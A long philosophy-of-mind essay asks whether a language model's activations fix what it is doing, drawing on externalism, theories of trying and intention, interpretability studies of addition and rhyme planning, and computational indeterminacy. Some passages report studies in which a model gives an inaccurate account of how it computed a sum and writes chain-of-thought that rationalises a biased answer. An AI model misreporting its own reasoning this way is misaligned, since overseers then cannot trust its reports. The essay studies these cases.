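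Steward discusses an objection of this kind from Diego Marconi, who doubted that running for President could be a sequence of bodily movements, because no movements would count as running for President without the right political institutions. Steward replies that the same is true of the prowler, and that a movement can be the action even if it needs a context to be so. (She also suspects that running for President is a loose series of actions rather than one.) By that reasoning, opening the folder at the second firm is the trespass, even though it is a trespass only because of the manager's decision.

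### What is the model's state about?

Even if the activations don't determine whether the model sent the email, they might determine what it was representing. According to content externalism, inner states don't always determine this even for people, because what a thought is about can depend on things outside the thinker.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth molecule for molecule, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Oscar is talking about H₂O, while his twin, who has never come across any, is talking about XYZ. Their heads match, so something outside their heads must account for the difference. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs.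 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Oscar's twin could not be an exact duplicate, because the human body is mostly water. Putnam's other examples, such as one that swaps aluminium and molybdenum, avoid this problem.

Tyler Burge's 1979 example changes the community instead of the chemistry. A man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. There the man's belief could be true, but it would be a different belief, about a different condition.

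Thoughts can still be in the head if either argument is right. Davidson compared them to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Not everyone accepts the examples. Tim Crane holds that Burge's man has the same concept in both communities, since he would reason and behave the same way in each, and that this concept isn't the concept of arthritis in either. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned about ghosts and phlogiston, which don't exist, so no real thing in their surroundings could have given those thoughts their content. This shows that some thoughts don't need a matching object, but it is less persuasive for Oscar's thoughts about water, since he has drunk water all his life.

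Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to AI using an invented system, SmartCredit. It gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and she is refused a mortgage as a result. Lucie asks what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network of ten layers with 128 neurons each, but this doesn't answer her question. The bank also tells her that programmers trained the network to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting network might have ended up rating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a short program that tries to divide 5009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards, then reports that it is prime. That program's computation does explain what its output means. They compare looking for meaning inside a neural network to examining the threads of a dollar bill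 to find out what makes it valuable.

The comparison is unfair to interpretability if it suggests that looking inside a model is pointless, and Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states can be part of the explanation. The experiment that swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one showed something about how the model reached its answer that studying its surroundings would not have revealed. Externalism addresses the separate question of why the feature is about Texas. Williams and colleagues treat that question as open and ask whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs from the environment, to the model's outputs or to something else.

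Theories designed for people need some adapting before they apply to networks. One explanation of why a person's visual experience represents a snake is that human eyesight evolved among dangerous snakes, but networks didn't evolve. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training can take the place of natural selection, and that cats causally affect a model's activations through text about cats. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism to ask whether models produce meaningful language or are more like ants whose trails in the sand happen to resemble it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can borrow a word's reference from other people only by intending to use the word as they do. If that objection succeeds, a model's words have no meaning for its activations to determine. The activations determine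 only part of the meaning if the objection fails because models inherit meaning from a community.

The Twin Earth problem can also arise in ordinary deployments. Suppose two companies each have a server called Atlas, and each tells its agent, in identical words, to shut Atlas down at midnight. The two agents' activations match, but one company's Atlas is a spare test machine and the other's takes a hospital's bookings. If the text never mentions bookings, nothing in either model can show which machine its instruction refers to.

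*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Phi-3's output shifted measurably towards the source input, but when Phi-3 wrote freely, its subject matter diverged from the source's. In terms of the vehicle and content distinction, the experiment transferred the vehicle but apparently not its content. This suggests that an activation's role depends on the network around it, which is a reason for caution when interpreting single activations. The experiment did not, however, compare two runs whose activations match throughout.

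### Falling back on the attempt

The defender has a stronger reply to the mail example, which is that the agent tried to email Novak both times. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby, who both published books on action in 1980, argue that every intentional action involves trying. This includes tying your shoes with no trouble, though it sounds odd to say you "tried" to do it. As The Brains Blog's *Are you trying?* (2016) explains, O'Shaughnessy thinks an odd remark can still be true, and that unusual situations reveal the trying that was there all along.

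The favourite examples are cases where an action unexpectedly fails. In one of Hornsby's, somebody holds down a person's anaesthetised arm, and the person tries to raise it and believes that it has gone up. If this felt no different to them from actually raising the arm, people whose arms do go up presumably try as well. According to Candlish and Wilson, both philosophers conclude that the trying happens in the brain. On this view, a model's sending an email would be a successful attempt, and its activations might determine the attempt.

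Steward accepts that all actions are tryings but denies that they occur inside the body. She uses Hornsby's example of Peter switching on a kettle, in which neurons fire, muscles contract, a finger moves, a switch goes down and an element heats up. Hornsby later argued that no amount of research could show how much of this series is Peter's action. Steward replies that, if so, it is strange to locate the action in his brain. She compares him with a washing machine, whose inner switches and circuits help cause the clothes to spin. The whole machine spins them, and anyone in the room can watch it do so. By the same reasoning, a model's activations would help cause what it tries to do, but they would not be the trying.

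In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig goes further and denies that there is any such thing as trying. He takes "She tried to open the door" to be short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", such as turning a knob or pushing. On this view, a paralysed man who tries to raise his arm begins to carry out his intention, although nothing moves. Anyone studying a model's activations would therefore need to look for an intention rather than an attempt. David-Hillel Ruben also resists identifying trying with brain activity. According to the review of *The Metaphysics of Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that a patient in a similar case tried to raise his arm, but not that the firing of the patient's neurons was the trying. The reviewer isn't sure that Ruben has ruled this out.

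These disputes about where trying happens, or whether it is a thing at all, don't affect the reply to the mail example. If the agent has intentions, it acted with the same intention in both runs. The case of the two Atlas agents is harder to answer, because one was trying to shut down a test machine and the other a hospital's booking system, just as Oscar tries to fetch water while his twin tries to fetch XYZ. If externalism is right about thoughts, it also applies to attempts, because an attempt is an attempt to do something in particular.

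The payroll example raises a different problem because neither agent tried to trespass. Ludwig notes that trying, like acting intentionally, depends on how the action is described. A list of what an agent tried to do will therefore leave out everything it did unintentionally, including the second agent's trespass.

People often blame someone for attempting harm, even if the attempt fails. A man who stirs sugar into his rival's coffee, believing it is arsenic, has shown much the same character as a successful poisoner. Testing with mocks relies on the similar idea that a model that tries to do harm in a convincing test might well try it on a live system. But people also blame each other for carelessness, and whether someone was careless can depend on their surroundings. Suppose the manager who withdrew access to the payroll folder had left a notice in a directory that the agent could easily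 have opened but didn't. The agent then overlooked a warning. If the manager had told nobody, there would have been no warning to overlook, yet the agent's activations could have been the same.

### Is narrow content enough for prediction?

Another reply grants that Oscar and his twin mean different things by "water" but questions whether the difference helps explain their behaviour. Both go to the tap when they are thirsty, so an explanation should mention only what they share. In 1987 Jerry Fodor argued for this reason that psychology needs narrow content, which any exact duplicate would share. People behave as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires, but a thing's causal powers, he thought, depend only on its internal properties. An astronaut who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, because a fair test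 would put them both in the same place. Oscar and his twin would have the same effects if they were in the same place, so the content that explains their behaviour must be content they share. Egan also argues that psychology should classify states narrowly (*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, 1999).

Burge answered that scientists often identify causal powers relative to normal surroundings. A heart differs from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor himself later gave up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

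Philosophers have also struggled to say what narrow content is. The twins seem able to share the content "the clear liquid that fills the lakes", but "liquid" and "lake" may depend on surroundings as "water" does. Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a rule for determining what a thought is about from the thinker's surroundings. For Oscar's thought, the rule gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is neither true nor false by itself, and so isn't content.

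An engineer may not mind that the same activations can belong to different actions. For the mail agent, she could use the rule that this call emails Novak if the server is live and emails nobody if it is a mock. She would still have to find out whether the server is live, but then she could work out the action.

Narrow facts are enough to predict the next token, apart from the random draw, and it makes no difference whether "water" means H₂O. But Timothy Williamson argues that wide content gives a better understanding of what people will do later on, because their later actions depend on how their surroundings respond. The mail runs stay matched only until Novak answers the email she received, and anyone predicting next week's messages needs to know which run was live. A defender of narrow content can say that the forecaster should describe the agent and the world separately and then combine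 the two. That is possible in principle, but the forecast then depends on more than the activations.

### Narrow and wide descriptions

The mail example suggests a test for any description of what a model did. The description is wide if it could go from true to false when the rest of the world changes but every activation stays the same. Activations can't determine whether a wide description is true. If only changes inside the model could make the description false, it is narrow. The table applies this test to the live run.

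| Description | What it needs besides the activations |
|---|---|
| It gave the tool call's first token the highest score | Nothing |
| It produced the tool call | Nothing, since later activations record each token drawn |
| It tried to email the customer named in the text | Possibly nothing, if narrow content exists |
| It tried to email Ana Novak | A link between the name in the text and that woman |
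| It emailed Ana Novak | A working mail server |
| It committed the shop to a refund | Authority from the shop |
| It would have asked first if the refund had been larger | The model's weights |

Most of the disagreement is about the third row. An internalist would say that the activations could determine that the model is attempting something of this general kind, while a thorough externalist would say that even "email" and "customer" depend on a world with post and shops. Fodor's way of dividing the question offers a compromise. Inner facts decide what kind of state something is, such as a belief or an intention, and outer facts help decide what it is about.

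The last row shows that a description can be narrow even if the activations don't determine whether it applies. Suppose two models differ only in the vector each stores for reading a certain word, and that word never appears in the run. All their activations match, but the models might behave quite differently if the word did appear. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction when they place a model's lasting representations in its weights and its momentary ones in its activations. Descriptions of purpose often depend on what a model would do with different input. If the agent emailed Novak to keep her informed, it probably wouldn't have emailed her had it read that she already knew. Activations from a run in which it read no such thing don't settle whether it still would have.

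## Does knowing the mechanism tell us what the model is doing?

Someone who knows a model's mechanism can often work out what the model would have done with a different input. The activations from a single run aren't enough to determine this. Arithmetic is a good test of how much we can learn from a mechanism about what a model is doing, because everyone agrees on what adding is and researchers have traced how several models do it.

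### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the study that included the Dallas experiment, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The researchers plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, to see what the feature responded to. They found two parallel paths.

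When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, but neither path includes a step for carrying.

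When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the circuit behind "95" in this longer conversation too, and found the same features as before. Claude's answer was therefore wrong about how it added, although it did add, and the method it described does give 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums by a separate process that produced the two paths.

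### One feature in several activities

The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict the end of a measurement that began at minute 6 and would probably last 38 or 39 minutes. In a list of academic references, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

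The label "adding 6 and 9" is therefore well supported, but "adding" would be a poor answer to the question of what the model was doing with the reference. The model was filling in a date by adding, much as Anscombe's man replenished the water supply by operating the pump. A sum can play different roles even in plain arithmetic. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but features that respond to the rest of the expression lead it to use the 9 as an intermediate step and answer 27.

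All of this is consistent with the claim that a model's activations, taken together, determine what it is doing. The journal reference also activated features for journals founded around 1960, which we would not expect from a sum alone. But a researcher who recognises a familiar mechanism has not yet identified what the model is using it for, and may have found only part of it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured a small fraction of what was happening in the model.

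### Different mechanisms for the same task

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices, which is the right computation because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill. It might represent the numbers in decimal or binary, and add them with cogs or transistors.

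"Claude added 36 and 59" belongs to the computational level, the two paths belong to the algorithmic level, and the chips in a data centre belong to the implementation level. The levels are partly independent because different algorithms can compute the same thing and different hardware can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, an older open model, and found that it represents numbers as points on a helix, a curve that winds round as it climbs. They propose that some of its middle layers combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, and that later layers use it to produce the answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, because adding angles is like moving an hour hand forward five hours from 9 to 2. A helix can record both the size of a number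 and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, so GPT-J's method may be more like Claude's than it first appears. Both models add, though neither uses the method children learn at school.

Some descriptions of what a model did depend more closely on the mechanism. For example, whether it worked out an answer or recalled it depends on the steps it took, which a correct answer doesn't reveal. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its answers on the training examples may be just as good before the change as after it, even though a compact general circuit has replaced the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models use simple shortcuts and more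 general circuits in parallel, so a model may both recall an answer and work it out.

### Do the activations fix the computation?

All this assumes that someone who knew every activation could say which computation the model had performed. Philosophers have doubted this about physical systems in general. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock runs simple programs. One such program might alternate between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical condition differs from minute to minute, so someone could label its conditions at 12:00, 12:02 and 12:04 "A" and its conditions at 12:01, 12:03 and 12:05 "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order.

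David Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run of the program, while a system that really runs the program would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, accepts this reply but describes a device that meets Chalmers's conditions and still computes two different functions at once.

The device has two inputs and one output, each of which carries a low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (over 5) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To use the device as a logic gate, an engineer has to treat each range as a 0 or a 1. Low counts as 0 and high as 1, but the middle range could count as either.

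| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If the middle voltage counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If it counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR. Both readings fit every possible input, and a complete record of the voltages gives no reason to prefer either. Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir builds a row of four gates by alternating this device with a similar one that computes AND on either reading. The row computes AND four times on one reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on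 the other.

A further ambiguity can remain after someone has grouped the voltages. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir consider a device that adds, so that inputs of 2 and 3 give 5. If each number x in the device stands for 2ˣ, the same operation multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32. Slide rules use this principle to multiply by adding lengths, with the scale marked so that the total length gives the product.

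Philosophers disagree about what determines which function a device computes. Shagrir says it is what the device's states represent, Gualtiero Piccinini says it is how the device interacts with its surroundings, and Egan and others say it depends on what scientists want to explain. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo answer that the device computes a more basic function with three values, the one in the first two columns of the table, rather than AND or OR. The inside of the device would then determine which function it computes. A later paper, *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir, 2018), objects that this could undermine the idea of two machines computing the same thing. An ordinary AND gate has only two values, so it would not be computing the same function as Shagrir's device, even in a circuit where either would work.

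A language model's vocabulary settles this question for the output, because it assigns each score to a particular token. No such list exists for the layers between input and output. Researchers who treat activations above some threshold as "Texas" have chosen one way to group those activations, and another might also fit. Shagrir doesn't claim that every physical system is ambiguous in this way, so researchers still have to find out how often networks are.

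### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, published in 1982, concerns what a person means by "plus". Suppose that someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) defines as follows:

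x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so their past answers don't settle whether 125 or 5 is right. Kripke argues that their disposition to say 125 doesn't settle it either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Their dispositions show what they will say, which may differ from what they should say given what they meant. He thought the same of machines. A calculator that gives 5 has malfunctioned only by some standard, such as what its designer intended.

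Networks raise a similar problem. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It conforms equally to the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. Claude's addition features behaved as expected for numbers up to 99, but so would the features of a model that added incorrectly from 100 upwards. This matters in practice because networks often fail outside the range of their training. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) notes that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items may well fail on a list of 20,000.

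Part of Kripke's question can be answered for a model, because its weights determine how it scores the possible answers to any sum, and anyone can run it to see those scores. But the weights do not determine whether a wrong answer is a failed attempt at addition or a correct value of some unusual function. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), a paper on language and AI, appeals to social conventions for the standard that Kripke's sceptic asks for. On that approach, a wrong answer from Claude is a mistake in adding because the user asked for a sum and arithmetic has established rules, and neither the request nor the rules are part of the circuit.

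### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could check a vast number of possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

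The researchers first tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

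The researchers did not count labellings that merely swap 0 and 1, so these variations are not trivial. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at around four. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

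Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far simpler than language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. Part of the reason it might is that XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few cases that could show an explanation is wrong. Language offers many more, and the experiment with several gates suggests that extra demands do reduce the problem.

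### When the translation does the work

The matching tests rely on an idea called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a system implements an algorithm. Someone needs a translation from the states of the network to the states of the algorithm, and another from changes made to the network to changes made to the algorithm. For every change i in a suitable set, the following must hold:

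translation of (network run after change i) = algorithm run after the matching change

This is much stricter than Putnam's treatment of the rock, because it covers what would happen as well as what did. But a lot depends on which translations are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complex, one exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, among them that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would do next, and supply an activation that makes the network do it.

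Another test used Pythia, a family of small open language models. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. With a flexible translation between the algorithm and the model's activations, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. A perfect match found this way is therefore not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

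### Narrowing the choice

A natural remedy is to allow only simple translations. Many researchers already use linear ones, which amount to describing the activations in different coordinates. In the experiment with names, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability. But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation would miss it.

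Linear translations can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment about a model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is plural. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but whose output connects to nothing, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Yet a linear translation can combine the idle neuron's direction with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activations along this combined direction makes it look as if the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women. The researchers found false features of this kind in real models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing such swapping tests is necessary for an account of a mechanism to be true, but not sufficient.

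Interventions can still rule out many explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare them to holding a magnet near two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. New kinds of intervention can separate explanations that earlier ones could not, though several explanations may still fit all the results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if an explanation matches the network under interventions, this need not show where in the network a step takes place.

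It also matters whether researchers fit an explanation to the test. In both of the Sutter studies, researchers trained the translation to match the algorithm as closely as possible. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects of changing any features, so the move from 1995 to 1998 could easily not have happened. That makes the move better evidence than a high score from a translation that was trained to score well.

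Simplicity is of limited help in deciding what a model is doing. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. Simplicity also favours plus over quus, but Kripke replied that it can only help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic was asking what that fact could be.

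Testing predictions on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names absent from its training data, the match was poor. There is reason to expect a translation to work on unfamiliar inputs if it captures a real step in the model's computation, but no particular reason if the translation does the computation itself. Geiger and colleagues also recommend judging explanations by how well they generalise and predict. The addition circuit does well by this standard, because a feature that the researchers identified in bare sums also affects dates in journal references. New inputs can also distinguish plus from quus, though each input tests only one sum.

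Méloux and colleagues suggest that if several explanations predict equally well, it may not matter which is correct. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to control the model. But suppose an agent deletes a directory, and one explanation says it checked for a backup first while another says it didn't. If both explanations fit all the evidence, we aren't justified in claiming that the agent checked.

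Testing Shagrir's device on new inputs can't show whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, because both readings predict the same voltages. What the device is connected to might settle the question. If its output goes to a lock that opens only at a high voltage, the middle range works as a 0 and the device is an AND gate. If the output goes instead to an alarm that rings at anything above a low voltage, the middle range works as a 1 and the device is an OR gate.

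## Do models have internal states that work like intentions?

On the causal view of action, an intention is an inner state that controls what an agent does. If that is right, researchers could look for intentions inside a model much as they looked for the steps of addition, by finding a state with the right causes and effects. They would first need to know which causes and effects make a state an intention. Michael Bratman gave a detailed answer in a 1987 book.

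### What an intention does

Suppose a woman wants to visit her brother in Leeds on Saturday but also wants a quiet weekend at home. She can want both, because desires can conflict. Once she decides to go, she has an intention, which affects her thinking and behavior in ways that a desire alone need not. She stops weighing the visit against the quiet weekend, and she won't reconsider unless she learns something important, such as that her brother is ill. The intention also constrains her other intentions, so she turns down a lunch in London on the same day. It also leads her to work out how to get to Leeds.

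These are partly standards of rationality, so it is irrational to intend to be in both Leeds and London at noon on the same day. But they also describe how intentions usually work, and researchers can test whether a model's internal states work this way.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher who co-wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draws on Bratman in a paper called "Intention-like representations in language models?". It compares two kinds of internal state with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

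- Directive function: the state works to bring something about, like the shopper's list, rather than to record how things are, like the detective's.
- Reach into the future: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstract content: someone who intends to find a well-paid job may not have decided which job.
- Commitment: the state settles on one option, fits with the agent's other intentions and resists reconsideration.
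- Planning: the state prompts the agent to find means and rules out conflicting plans.

In *Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about the paper, Williams suggests that intentions may have a cluster of characteristic features, each of which is a matter of degree. If a state has only some of these features, there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether the model has intentions.

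### Function vectors

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "rich, poor; young, old; big, small; up", a model will probably continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the internal state that carries the task from the examples to the answer. Their method, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise, starts with attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers found the heads that contributed most to success at a task, averaged each head's output over many examples of it, and added up the averages:

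function vector = Σ (average output of head h on the task), over the chosen heads h

The averaging removes what is specific to individual words and keeps what the examples have in common. When the researchers added the antonym vector while a model was processing the single word "common", with no examples, the model produced "rare". Other vectors made models translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries. A function vector therefore causes a kind of behaviour without specifying which word to produce, much as an intention to contradict someone doesn't specify what to say.

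### Planning a rhyme

Williams's other candidate is the output feature, which pushes a model towards producing something, unlike a feature that responds to something in the input. The best-known examples come from a poetry experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

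The researchers' graph showed that important steps toward choosing the last word of that second line took place at the line break, before the model had produced any of the line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that end that way, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active at the new-line token and helped raise the score of "rabbit" when the model reached the end of the line. The model could have written most of the line without looking ahead, then picked a last word that rhymed and made sense, which is what the researchers had expected.

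To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. Of the tokens where they tried this, only the line break affected the last word. The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit".

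Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line. It ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their replacement model missed some features.

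This is strong evidence that a state present before the line began controlled how the line went. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet who meant to write a couplet and noticed that she was heading for "green" would probably change the line to make it rhyme, whereas the model didn't. The injection may have overwhelmed any tendency to do so.

### Do other models plan ahead?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also to write words that prepare for it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations isn't enough. They point out that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even if that model doesn't plan.

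Some Qwen-3 models plan ahead over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an" because features for "accountant" are already active. Switching such features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and making them five times stronger helped in cases where it had wrongly chosen "a". With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but unlike Claude, even the large ones did not choose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it.

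*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. They replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which rely on the last word of the first line throughout. A probe alone would suggest that all three models had a plan at the line break.

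Smaller models show even less foresight. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) redirected rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by injecting features at the last token of the prompt, but that token comes immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin later reported in a correction that the same intervention has no effect at the line break. So planning a rhyme seems to be specific to certain models rather than a consequence of producing text one token at a time.

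### How far do these states resemble intentions?

Williams finds the first three properties largely present. Function vectors and output features both cause a particular kind of behaviour, which is enough for a directive function in one sense. Some philosophers think a directive state also needs the right history, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so. A model trained only to predict existing text doesn't produce its own text during training, so its output features might be a side effect of states that were useful for prediction. Training that rewards a model for its own responses could supply the right history. Another difficulty is that function vectors and output features can be active while a model is still reading a prompt, when they aren't producing any output and may only describe the text.

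There is modest evidence that a model's internal states can concern text it has yet to produce. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams cites cases in which a state concerns something at least ten tokens away. *What's the plan?* (2026) offers a longer-range case. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes a chain of thought that rationalises that answer, so it must have represented the answer before it began writing. However, whatever biased the model is usually still in the prompt, so the model could draw on it at every step, much as Llama draws on the first line again when it produces its rhyme. It is easier to show that internal states have abstract content, since one antonym vector works for many different words.

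Williams sees the weakest resemblance in commitment. At the line break, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and all of them seem to influence what the model writes next. This makes them more like the woman's competing desires than her decision to go to Leeds. Because of random sampling, a model might also end the poem with "rabbit" only seven times in ten.

The random draw matters less than the rival features. People can settle a question by tossing a coin, and at temperature zero the model would write "rabbit" every time, even though the "habit" feature would be just as active. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) goes further, arguing that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how language models operate. But a complete description at one of Marr's levels doesn't exclude a true description at another. For example, a full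 account of the chemistry in the woman's brain would not rule out that she had decided to visit her brother.

Jacopin reports that in the small models, once early layers have computed an answer, no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. The woman's intention is stable in a different way. She doesn't keep reconsidering it, but she would if her brother fell ill, and a state that no reason could change would not be a commitment. The layers also compute only a single token, whereas Bratman's intentions have to last while circumstances change.

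The case for planning is better, at least for output features. A feature for finding a rhyme activates features for words that would supply one, which resembles moving from an end to possible means. Williams calls the evidence fairly strong, with reservations. The "rabbit" feature doesn't rule out "habit" the way the woman's plan to be in Leeds rules out lunch in London. Planning also depends on commitment, because people can't work out the details of a trip until they have chosen where to go, so doubts about commitment also apply to planning.

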